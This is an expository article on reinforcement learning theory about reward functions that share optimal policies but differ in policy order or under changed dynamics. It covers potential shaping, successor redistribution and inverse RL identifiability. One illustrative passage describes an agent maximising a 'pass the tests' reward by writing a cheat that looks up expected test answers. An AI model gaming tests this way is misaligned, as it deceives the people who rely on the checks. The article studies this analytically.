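# When reward functions with identical optimal policies come apart

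## Reward functions, optimal policies and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, receives a number called the reward after each step it takes. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A designer who wants particular behaviour therefore has to express it through a reward function, which assigns a reward to every possible step.

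Different reward functions can make the same course of action optimal. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which course is best. Other changes keep the best course the same but reorder the rest, so that the second-best option under one reward function is the worst under another. These differences do not affect the behaviour of an agent that always finds the best course in a fixed environment. They start to matter when the reward function is used in a new environment or given to an imperfect agent. Both situations occur in practice, since engineers train robots in simulators and then run them on real floors, and few complex agents are perfect.

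### Environments, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from six parts:

- a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in
- a finite set of actions
- the transition dynamics τ(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'
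- a probability distribution over starting states
- the reward function R(s, a, s'), the reward for going from s to s' by way of a
- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward

The word "Markov" marks an assumption: where the agent goes next depends on its present state and action, whatever happened before.

In this example, a delivery robot has two states, the depot and the shop. In either state it can drive, which always takes it to the other, or wait, which leaves it where it is. Driving to the shop earns a reward of 6, driving back earns 3, and waiting earns 0. The robot starts at the depot, and the discount factor γ is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value.

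A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always drive" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the depot, always drive at the shop". Following a policy produces a path through the states, and the return of that path is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Chance can enter through the starting state, the policy or the dynamics, so one policy may produce many paths. The expected return is the average over all of them, with each path weighted by its probability:

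J(π) = E[G]

"Always drive" produces a single path, and its expected return is 6 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.125 × 3 + … = 10.

J scores a policy as a whole. To see where a policy does well or badly, researchers use the value function V(s), the expected return from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next reward and everything after it:

V(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')], with a drawn from π and s' from the dynamics

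Under "always drive", V is 10 at the depot and 8 at the shop, and the two numbers support each other: 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, and 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. The Q-function does the same for a single action. It is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')], with a held fixed

If the robot waits one step at the depot and then drives forever, it gets 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The advantage, Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much a single departure from the policy gains or loses. Waiting at the depot has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5.

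For the best possible behaviour, a maximum over actions replaces the policy's average:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s') + γV⋆(s')]

The optimal Q-function Q⋆(s, a) follows from V⋆ in the same way as before. An action is optimal in a state if it maximises Q⋆ there, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state. "Always drive" is optimal because waiting lowers the return by 5 at the depot and by 4 at the shop. At least one optimal policy always exists, and if several actions are optimal in a state, any mixture of them is too.

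Every optimal policy maximises J, but Skalse points out that a policy can maximise J without being optimal. J doesn't depend on what the policy does in states it never visits. If the robot could also drive to a garage but never does, its behaviour in the garage has no effect on J, however bad it would be.

Many papers write the reward as R(s, a) and leave out the next state. When the dynamics are fixed, replacing R(s, a, s') with its average over the next states that a might lead to doesn't change J, V or Q. Skalse keeps the third argument because the averaged reward matches the original only under the dynamics used to compute the average.

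### The return as a dot product

We can also compute J from how often the agent makes each transition, with later visits discounted, instead of following the agent through time. Much of the theory of comparing rewards relies on this method. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls these totals discounted visit counts, but the more common name is the occupancy measure.

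η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s')

The expected reward at step t is a sum over transitions of probability times reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add up over all steps, collect the terms that belong to the same transition, and the expected return becomes

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s') R(s, a, s') = η · R

where the sum runs over all transitions. The dot stands for the dot product of two lists of numbers: multiply them entry by entry and add. The always-driving robot goes to the shop at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives a count of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. It drives back at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a count of 2/3. Then J = 4/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 10, as before. The counts add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ), and they would do so for any policy. Some authors, among them Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 and form a probability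 distribution.

The counts in the formula depend only on the policy, the starting states, the dynamics and the discount factor, not on the reward. For a given policy, J is linear in the reward, so multiplying R by ten multiplies J by ten, and adding two reward functions adds their expected returns.

This linearity also has a geometric interpretation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of occupancy measures that policies can produce in a given environment. This set is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a convex polygon, and its corners come from policies that never randomise. A reward function defines a direction in this space. An optimal policy's occupancy measure is a point farthest along that direction, and finding it is a linear programming problem. Two reward functions can define quite different directions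 but have the same farthest corner, in which case they share an optimal policy.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring which reward function an agent was maximising from its observed behaviour. Kang gives the examples of an economist who studies workers' choices between job offers to learn their preferences, a health researcher who studies doctors' treatment decisions to learn how they weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert drivers. The data in such cases contain states, actions and next states, but not rewards.

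To infer reward from behaviour, the observer needs an assumption about how the two relate, which Skalse calls a behavioural model. The simplest is that the agent behaves optimally. Ng and Russell (2000) started from this assumption in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A trivial example is the reward function that is zero everywhere. It gives every policy an expected return of 0, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour the observer sees.

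The set is large because expected return is linear in the reward. A policy with visit counts η maximises the expected return for R exactly when η · R ≥ η′ · R for the counts η′ of every other policy. If R satisfies these inequalities, so does any positive multiple of R, and the sum of any two solutions is also a solution. A single nonzero solution therefore implies infinitely many, and the solutions differ in more than scale. Potential shaping gives further solutions by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of states.

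More data of the same kind would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. The same problem arises in recent applications of IRL. *IR³* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct the reward used to train a language model on human feedback. The method fits a reward function that can distinguish one response by the trained model from several by the model before that training. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can induce the same policy.

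### Three actions, three reward functions

A very small environment is enough to show what can hide behind a shared optimum. The agent makes one choice among three actions, A, B and C, and then the episode ends. Write x, y and z for the probabilities with which a policy chooses A, B and C. Since everything happens at the first step, discounting plays no role and the visit counts are just x, y and z. Three reward functions compete:

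| Reward function | A | B | C | Expected return J | Best action | Best action without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2x + y | A | B |
| R2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2x + z | A | C |
| R3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20x + 10y | A | B |

Under all three reward functions, always choosing A is the only optimal policy. (The zero reward also makes B and C optimal, so its set of optimal policies is different.) An observer who watches three optimal agents, one for each reward function, sees them all choose A every time.

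The expected return under R3 is ten times that under R1 for every policy, so R1 and R3 share a ranking of all policies as well as an optimum. R1 and R2 rank some policies differently. A policy that splits evenly between A and B has an expected return of 1.5 under R1 and 1 under R2. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 has an expected return of 1.2 under R1 and 1.6 under R2. The first policy is therefore better under R1 but worse under R2.

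If A becomes unavailable, perhaps because the shop has run out of it or the agent has moved somewhere that never had it, an agent that maximises R1 picks B and an agent that maximises R2 picks C. For any policy that never chooses A, the expected return is y under R1 and z under R2. Since y + z = 1, any increase in return under one reward function is an equal decrease under the other. Someone who had inferred R2 from the choice of A, when the true reward function was R1, would now build an agent that picks C, the worst available option under R1.

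The possible policies in this example form a triangle with corners A, B and C. R1 and R2 both increase towards A, but along the edge from B to C, one increases while the other decreases. A perfect agent chooses A whenever it is available, so this difference doesn't affect what it does.

Ng and Russell addressed degeneracy with a rule of thumb that prefers, among the reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. With rewards confined to the range from 0 to 2, a rule of this kind would select only (2, 0, 0). This recovers the choice of A but makes B and C equally good, which is false under both R1 and R2. The rule cannot correct this error because the observed choices contain no information about how B compares with C.

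Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider ambiguity about the reward function harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Confusing R1 with R2 is therefore harmless when choosing among A, B and C, but leads to the wrong choice when only B and C are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, face the same difficulty in carrying an expert's behaviour over to new environments, where the reward functions that explain the old behaviour may induce different policies.

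The agent matters as well as the environment. R1 and R3 are interchangeable for a perfect maximiser, whether or not A is available. But suppose an agent makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when more reward is at stake. Choosing B over A loses it 1 unit of reward under R1 and 10 under R3, so it would choose A more reliably under R3, and the tenfold difference in scale would affect its behaviour. For which environments and agents does the difference between two reward functions with the same optimal policies have no effect on behaviour?

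## How closely two reward functions can agree

Whether two reward functions are interchangeable depends on how much they agree on. A shared optimum is only a little agreement. From weakest to strongest, two reward functions can

- share at least one optimal policy
- have the same set of optimal policies
- have the same policy order, which means that they rank every pair of policies alike
- give the same preferences over lotteries of trajectories, where a trajectory is a complete path through the environment and a lottery is any probability distribution over such paths
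- be identical

Each grade of agreement implies all the weaker ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe a classical view on which two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. They object that this view leaves open how good every other behaviour is.

### One shared optimum, or all of them

Suppose an agent has to write a program that a set of tests will check. It can write a correct solution, a cheat that looks up the expected answers to the tests and works on nothing else, or a program that crashes. A reward function for "solve the task" gives these programs 1, 0 and 0. A reward function for "pass the tests" gives them 1, 1 and 0. Writing the correct solution is optimal under both. Writing the cheat, or tossing a coin to choose between the cheat and the correct solution, is optimal only under "pass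 the tests".

An agent that perfectly maximises "pass the tests" may therefore never solve the task, because the reward function doesn't determine how the agent breaks ties. Similarly, someone who sees an agent write only correct solutions cannot tell which of the two reward functions it maximises. Skalse proves more generally that an observer can infer the full set of optimal policies from an agent's behaviour if the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under any other rule for breaking ties, some pair of reward functions with different sets of optimal policies produces the same behaviour.

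Sharing an optimal policy is also not transitive. "Pass the tests" shares one optimal policy with "solve the task" and another with "write the cheat", which gives a reward of 1 for the cheat and 0 for anything else. But "solve the task" and "write the cheat" have no optimal policy in common.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards its goal. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is optimal, and that problem prompted the study of reward changes that preserve the optimum. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

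In the slides' simplified problem, the states form a row with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose each step to the right also earns a bonus of 3. A step right followed by a step left then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step to the left fixes this. The total bonus then depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so it is zero whenever the agent returns to its starting state.

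Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. To see what it does to the return of a trajectory that starts in s₀, add up the extra terms with their discounts:

G₂ = G₁ + Σₜ [γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)]

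Each positive term cancels against the negative term of the following step. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, and γ is below 1, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Therefore

G₂ = G₁ − Φ(s₀)

Shaping lowers every return from a state s by Φ(s), whatever actions and transitions follow. V(s) and Q(s, a) fall by the same amount for every policy, so their difference, the advantage, doesn't change. J falls by the average of Φ over the starting states, which is the same for all policies, so the order of policies doesn't change either. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so these results hold under any dynamics, provided that the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the agent.

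The delivery robot shows how much the rewards can change. It earned 6 for driving to the shop, 3 for driving back and 0 for waiting, with γ = 0.5. Let Φ be 4 at the shop and 0 at the depot. Driving to the shop now earns 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, driving back earns 3 − 4 = −1, and waiting at the shop earns 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2. Although driving back now has a negative reward, "always drive" is still optimal, and its expected return from the depot is still 10.

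Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) in every state. This doesn't hold when episodes can end and the reward after the end stays at zero. An extra reward of 1 per step then favours longer episodes, which can change the optimal policy. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in states where an episode has ended.

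### Redistribution and scaling

Successor redistribution changes rewards across the possible next states but keeps the expected reward of each state and action. R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution if, for every s and a,

E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')], with s' drawn from the dynamics

Suppose the floor at the depot is icy, so that an attempt to drive reaches the shop with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. One reward function gives 8 for arriving and 0 for failing to leave. Another gives 4 for arriving and 12 for failing. Both give an average of 6 per attempt. No policy can change these probabilities, so V, Q and J agree for every policy, even though the second reward function gives more for failing than for arriving. Transitions with probability zero don't affect the average, so their rewards can take any value.

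Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every J by that number, so the order of policies stays the same.

### Keeping the optimum and changing the rest

All these changes preserve the order of all policies. A designer who only needs to keep the same optimal policies can make many more changes, and Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which ones. An optimal policy can take any optimal action in each state, so the optimal actions in each state determine the set of optimal policies. Some sets of policies therefore can't be the optimal set for any reward function. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the set contains only the policies that take different actions in the two states. For these policies to be optimal, both actions would have to be optimal in both states, but then the policies that take the same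 action in both states would be optimal too.

R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every s and a,

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁

Two reward functions have the same optimal policies in an environment if and only if they differ by such a transformation. This follows from the Bellman optimality equation, in which V⋆(s) is the maximum over actions of E[R + γV⋆(s')]. The condition on Ψ is this equation for R₂, with Ψ in place of V⋆. The equation has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, and the actions that reach the maximum are the optimal actions of R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as Ψ.

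The condition also gives a way to construct reward functions with the same optimal policies. One can choose any Ψ, set the expected reward of each optimal action so that equality holds, and give every other action any expected reward below the value that would make equality hold. In the three-action example, where the episode ends after one choice, Ψ at the start is the new reward for A, and B and C can have any rewards below it. R1 = (2, 1, 0) can therefore become R2 = (2, 0, 1) or (−5, −6, −1000).

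This freedom is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that any addition other than potential shaping can make a suboptimal policy optimal. Their theorem covers a designer who knows nothing more about the environment, whereas the recipe uses both the dynamics and the optimal actions of R₁. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats a case in between, where the dynamics are known but the addition F must preserve the optimal policies of every reward function R. All policies are optimal under the zero reward, so they must all be optimal under F alone, which means that F gives them all the same expected return. Adding F to any R therefore shifts every policy's J by the same constant and preserves the whole policy order.

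In the three-action example, adding F = (0, −1, 1) turns R1 into R2 without changing the best action. Adding the same F to (0.5, 0, 0) gives (0.5, −1, 1), which makes C the best action instead of A. An addition that reorders the other actions can therefore preserve the best one only if it is chosen for a particular reward function.

### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

Two reward functions rank policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, credit this theorem to a paper by Skalse and Abate from the same year. They also point out that numerical closeness is a poor guide to agreement. For example, R and 1000R are numerically far apart but rank all policies alike, while 0.001R and −0.001R are nearly equal but rank them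 in opposite orders.

The delivery robot illustrates the theorem with two states and two actions, so a reward function consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. On a dry floor every action has a single outcome, so four of the eight belong to transitions that never happen. Shaping accounts for two more, one for each state. A convenient choice for the remaining two is how much the robot loses by waiting once instead of driving, which is 5 at the depot and 4 at the shop. In general, Skalse shows that the number remaining after shaping and redistribution is the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions.

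If both losses are positive, "always drive" is the only optimal policy, whatever their sizes. But the order of the policies stays the same only if the losses keep the ratio 5 to 4, since scaling can change their sizes but not their ratio.

Suppose the robot now receives 4 for waiting at the depot and −4 for waiting at the shop, with the rewards for driving unchanged. The losses become 1 and 8:

| Policy | J under the original reward | J under the new reward |
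|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 10 | 10 |
| Drive to the shop, then wait there forever | 6 | 2 |
| Wait at the depot forever | 0 | 8 |

The optimum is the same, but the other two policies have changed places.

The hard half of the theorem is that no other change to the reward preserves the ranking of all policies. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a polytope, and J is a linear function on that polytope. Two linear functions rank all the points the same way only if, on the polytope, one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The positive multiple corresponds to scaling the reward. Shaping and redistribution add only a constant to J, and the same dimension count used for the robot shows that no other reward changes do so, as long as the agent can reach every state.

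Skalse proves that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has pairs of reward functions with the same optimal policies but different policy orders. In that exception, knowing the better action determines the order. In other environments, a particular reward function's optimal policies can still determine its policy order. For example, if we know that "pass the tests" rates the correct solution and the cheat equally, and both above a crash, we can rank all policies by how often they avoid the crash. "Solve the task" has a single optimal policy, which doesn't determine how the cheat and the crash rank against each other.

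### Lotteries over trajectories and the theory of utility

A policy order compares only the mixtures of trajectories that policies can produce, whereas preferences over lotteries compare all mixtures. On the icy floor, for example, the robot might reach the shop at the first attempt and then wait, or fail once and then wait forever. With rewards of 8 and 0, the first trajectory is better. With rewards of 4 and 12, the second is better, even though the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

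Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over lotteries of possible trajectories determine the reward function up to positive scaling, changes to the reward on transitions the agent can never reach, and potential shaping in which Φ has the same value in every starting state. Φ is restricted this way because a lottery can shift probability from one starting state to another, which no policy can do.

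Economics has a closely related result. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine this function only up to its scale and zero point, so U and aU + b represent the same preferences whenever a is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in the size of a degree and the position of zero.

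In reinforcement learning, trajectories take the place of outcomes, and the return G takes the place of utility. Scaling the reward changes the scale of G, and shaping with equal potentials at all starting states moves G's zero point. Shaping can also move reward between earlier and later steps of a trajectory without changing how its return compares with that of any other trajectory, a freedom that utility functions lack.

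Skalse warns that the parallel with policies is inexact, since policies in a given environment cannot produce every lottery. Two reward functions can rank all policies alike under all possible dynamics and still rank lotteries differently. Suppose there are two states, and an action in the first gives a reward of 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to the second. All other rewards are zero. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Under any dynamics, J is the discounted number of times the agent takes the action in the first state, multiplied by the action's average reward there. That average is positive under both reward functions, so they rank all policies alike. But they disagree on whether a guaranteed trajectory with one stay is better than a guaranteed trajectory with one move.

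### Sorting reward functions into cells

The grades of agreement fit into a more general scheme that Skalse and colleagues call the invariance partition. Take anything that one can compute from a reward function, such as its set of optimal policies, and put two reward functions in the same cell if the computation gives the same result for both. Every such object divides the space of all reward functions into cells. For the three-action example, the cells look like this:

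| Object computed from the reward | Changes that stay within a cell | R1 and R2 | R1 and R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations | Same cell | Same cell |
| Policy order | Shaping, redistribution, positive scaling | Different cells | Same cell |
| Preferences over lotteries | Shaping with equal Φ at all starts, positive scaling, changes to unreachable transitions | Different cells | Same cell |
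| Optimal Q-function | Redistribution | Different cells | Different cells |
| The reward function itself | None | Different cells | Different cells |

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still differ in other ways. R1 and R2 agree on which policies are optimal but rank the other policies differently. R1 and R3 rank all policies the same way, but an agent whose behaviour depends on the size of the rewards acts differently under each.

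The scheme divides reward functions into cells for both data sources and applications. Each cell of a data source contains reward functions that the data cannot distinguish, and each cell of an application contains those that serve it equally well. If every cell of the data source fits inside a cell of the application, the data are sufficient for that application, even if many reward functions remain possible. This always holds when one can compute the application's result from the data. For instance, the optimal Q-function determines which actions are optimal, so its cells lie inside those for the set of optimal policies.

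Some objects, such as Q-functions and trajectory returns, can't be ordered from coarse to fine. Redistribution preserves Q-functions but can change the returns of individual trajectories, while shaping with Φ equal to zero at the start changes Q-functions but preserves the returns of complete trajectories. Neither object's cells therefore fit inside the other's, and knowing both objects can narrow down the reward further than knowing either alone.

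### How much the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse considers most of this ambiguity unproblematic in practice. Under the standard models of noisy agents, an agent's behavior determines its reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Both changes keep the reward function in the same cell of the policy order, so a reward function inferred from such an agent ranks every policy correctly. The behavior of a perfectly optimal agent narrows down the reward function less, but enough to build another optimal agent. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for most kinds of data, including human comparisons of trajectories when people's errors depend on how close the two returns are.

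Their main exception is error-free comparisons. These may show that one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, but not by how much. An agent needs to know the size of those differences to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two.

The favourable conclusion is stronger when two reward functions share the whole policy order than when they share only the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues note that people often use reinforcement learning algorithms that are not guaranteed to find a globally optimal policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order. With the altered waiting rewards, a robot that falls short of the optimum might end up waiting at the depot, which earns 8 under the new reward and nothing under the original.

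Even the stronger result depends on two assumptions. The observer must have the right model of how the agent chooses, which Skalse calls unrealistic for real data. The inferred reward function must also be used in the environment where it was inferred, because redistribution is defined using the transition probabilities and shaping using the discount factor. If either changes, two reward functions that ranked policies the same way may no longer do so.

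## When the transition dynamics change

### Swapped controls

A game character stands between a goal on its right and a pit on its left. The agent presses one button, "right" or "left", and the episode ends. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal, and another gives 1 for pressing "right". As long as pressing "right" leads to the goal, a policy that presses "right" with probability p has an expected return of p under both reward functions. They have the same optimal policies, policy order and Q-functions, and they give the same preferences over lotteries of possible trajectories.

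If someone swaps the controls so that "right" leads to the pit, the same policy has an expected return of 1 − p under the first reward function and p under the second. Any change to the policy that raises one return now lowers the other by the same amount. Always pressing "right" earns the highest return under the second function but never reaches the goal.

The two reward functions already differed before the swap, but only on two transitions: pressing "right" and landing in the pit, and pressing "left" and reaching the goal. Both had probability zero under the old controls, so successor redistribution could change their rewards freely. After the swap, they are the only transitions that occur. An observer who had watched the agent press "right" under the old controls, however many times, would have no evidence about which button it would press now.

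### A perfect fit to the old dynamics

Swapping the controls is a drastic change, but a slight one can do as much damage. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any reward function R₁, any old dynamics τ₁ and any new dynamics τ₂. Choose a number L(s, a) for every state and action, as large or small as you like. Then there is a reward function R₂ that differs from R₁ only by successor redistribution under τ₁ and satisfies

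E[R₂(s, a, s')] = L(s, a), with s' drawn from τ₂

for every s and a at which τ₁ and τ₂ differ. R₂ therefore gives every policy the same expected return as R₁ under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics, its expected rewards can be anything at all wherever the dynamics have changed.

For each state and action, the proof treats the rewards R₂(s, a, s') for the various next states as unknowns. Their average under τ₁ must equal that of R₁, and their average under τ₂ must equal L(s, a). These two linear equations can conflict only if the transition probabilities under τ₁ are a multiple of those under τ₂. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that happens only if they are identical. Each state and action has its own unknowns, so one can solve the equations separately for each.

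In the icy floor example from the previous section, an attempt to drive to the shop succeeded with probability 0.75, so rewards of 8 for arriving and 0 for failing averaged 6. Rewards of 66 for arriving and −174 for failing would also have averaged 6. If the floor becomes a little icier and the probability falls to 0.7, the first pair of rewards averages 5.6, and driving is still a good idea. The second pair averages 0.7 × 66 − 0.3 × 174 = −6, and the best policy is to wait at the depot forever.

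These rewards are extreme, and a smaller change in probability would require more extreme ones. To move the average from 6 to −6, the gap between the two rewards must be 12 divided by the change in probability, which is 240 here and would be 1,200 for a change of 0.01. Capping the size of rewards helps rule out such reward functions only if their scale can be inferred from the data, and it can't be inferred from optimal behaviour. Dividing every reward by 1,000 turns 66 and −174 into 0.066 and −0.174 without changing the optimal policy on either floor.

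Skalse gives a stronger version of the result, using a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and ranges from 0, when they order policies the same way, to 1. It applies to any behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, including models of perfectly optimal agents and the standard noisy ones. If the new dynamics differ from the old by any amount in even one state, some reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well are a distance of 1 apart under the new dynamics.

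If the change is larger, moderate rewards are enough. In Skalse's example, an agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. The ground is slippery during learning, so pressing a direction moves the agent straight that way or diagonally to either side of it, each with probability 1/3. Later the ground is dry and the agent always goes straight. The first reward function gives 3 for a step straight to the right and 0 for a diagonal step. The second gives −3 for a step straight to the right and 3 for each diagonal step to the right. Both give the opposite values for steps to the left and 0 for steps straight up or down. On slippery ground, pressing "right" earns 1 on average under both, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0. On dry ground, the best action is "right" under the first reward function and "left" under the second.

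An engineer who learns a reward function in a simulator and uses it on a real robot faces this problem, because the simulator's dynamics will differ at least slightly from the real ones. An observer who watches the agent in the right environment but has a slightly wrong model of that environment's dynamics faces it too. Skalse derives the same lack of robustness for this case.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward function fits the data, but a learning algorithm might still learn a good one. An algorithm biased toward simple reward functions would be unlikely to pick 66 and −174 over 8 and 0, and Skalse notes that such a bias can help if the true reward function is probably simple too. But it does little to help in the example with the swapped controls, because "press right" is about as simple as "reach the goal".

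### Rewards that ignore the next state

The theorem relies on reward functions that depend on the next state. If a reward function has the form R(s, a), its average over next states is R(s, a), so no reward can be redistributed among them. Skalse and colleagues point out that the Q-function then determines the reward function completely. Papers that use this simpler form might therefore seem to avoid the problem.

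A task designer loses little by leaving the next state out of the reward function, because they can add auxiliary states that record what has just happened and attach the rewards to those. But someone who leaves it out when inferring a reward function from behaviour is assuming that the agent's true reward never depended on how an action turned out. Skalse adds that the restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it and the learning algorithm returns one that does too. In the example with the goal and the pit, the restriction would exclude "reach the goal" and leave "press right", even if the agent had been maximising "reach the goal".

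Suppose the assumption is correct. Some ambiguity remains, because redistribution and shaping can do together what neither can do alone. Among reward functions of the form R(s, a), redistribution by itself allows no change, and shaping by itself generally allows only a constant Φ. But one can apply shaping with any Φ and then replace the result with its average over next states:

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), with s' drawn from the old dynamics

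The result is again a function of state and action, and it ranks all policies as R₁ does under the old dynamics.

### Two ways of writing the same shaping

Potential shaping preserves the order of policies under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Averaged shaping looks almost identical but doesn't have this property.

Suppose an agent starts in a state where "right" leads to X and "left" leads to Y, and the episode ends when it leaves X or Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The potential Φ is 1 at X and 0 elsewhere. If the shaping term depends on the next state, the shaped reward is 0.9 for arriving at X, whichever action the agent took, and 1 − 1 = 0 for leaving it. If the shaping term is averaged over next states, the shaped reward is 0.9 for choosing "right", because "right" led to X under the dynamics used to compute the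 average, and also 0 for leaving X.

The table shows the return from each button before and after a swap of the controls.

| Reward function | "Right", old controls | "Left", old controls | "Right", swapped | "Left", swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped on next states | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Averaged shaping | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

After the swap, an agent with the averaged reward still presses "right", which now leads to Y, and its return under the original reward function falls from 0.9 to 0. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example in which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. After the swap, the agent goes round the wrong loop and collects negative reward forever.

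The averaged version fails because shaping works by cancellation. The agent receives γΦ(s') on the way into a state and gives up Φ(s') on the way out. With averaged shaping, it receives the amount for the state it would have entered under the old dynamics and gives up the amount for the state it really entered. Write E₁ for the average under the old dynamics and E₂ for the average under the new. Then

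γE₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = (γE₂[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) + γ(E₁[Φ(s')] − E₂[Φ(s')])

The first bracket is shaping for the new dynamics, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The last term adds reward for actions that led to high-potential states under the old dynamics. In the example, it is 0.9 for "right" and −0.9 for "left", which is enough to reverse the choice.

For a given Φ, this error shrinks with the change in the dynamics. If each button led to the wrong place only 1% of the time, an agent with the averaged reward from the table would still correctly press "right". But Φ can take any values without changing behaviour under the old dynamics. If Φ(X) is −100, the averaged reward becomes −90 for pressing "right" and 101 for leaving X. Under the old dynamics, "right" still earns −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9. With the 1% error rate, it earns −90 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 101 = −0.009, while "left" earns 0.9 × 0.01 ×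 101 = 0.909. The agent now presses "left" and almost always misses X. Leaving the next state out of the reward function therefore doesn't protect against small changes in the dynamics either.

### The advantage as a reward

For an optimal policy, the advantage function from the first section is

Adv⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV⋆(s')] − V⋆(s)

The advantage is the original reward after averaged shaping with V⋆ as the potential. It can therefore be used as a reward function, and under the old dynamics it ranks all policies correctly. It is also easy to learn from, since it immediately reflects the long-term consequences of each action.

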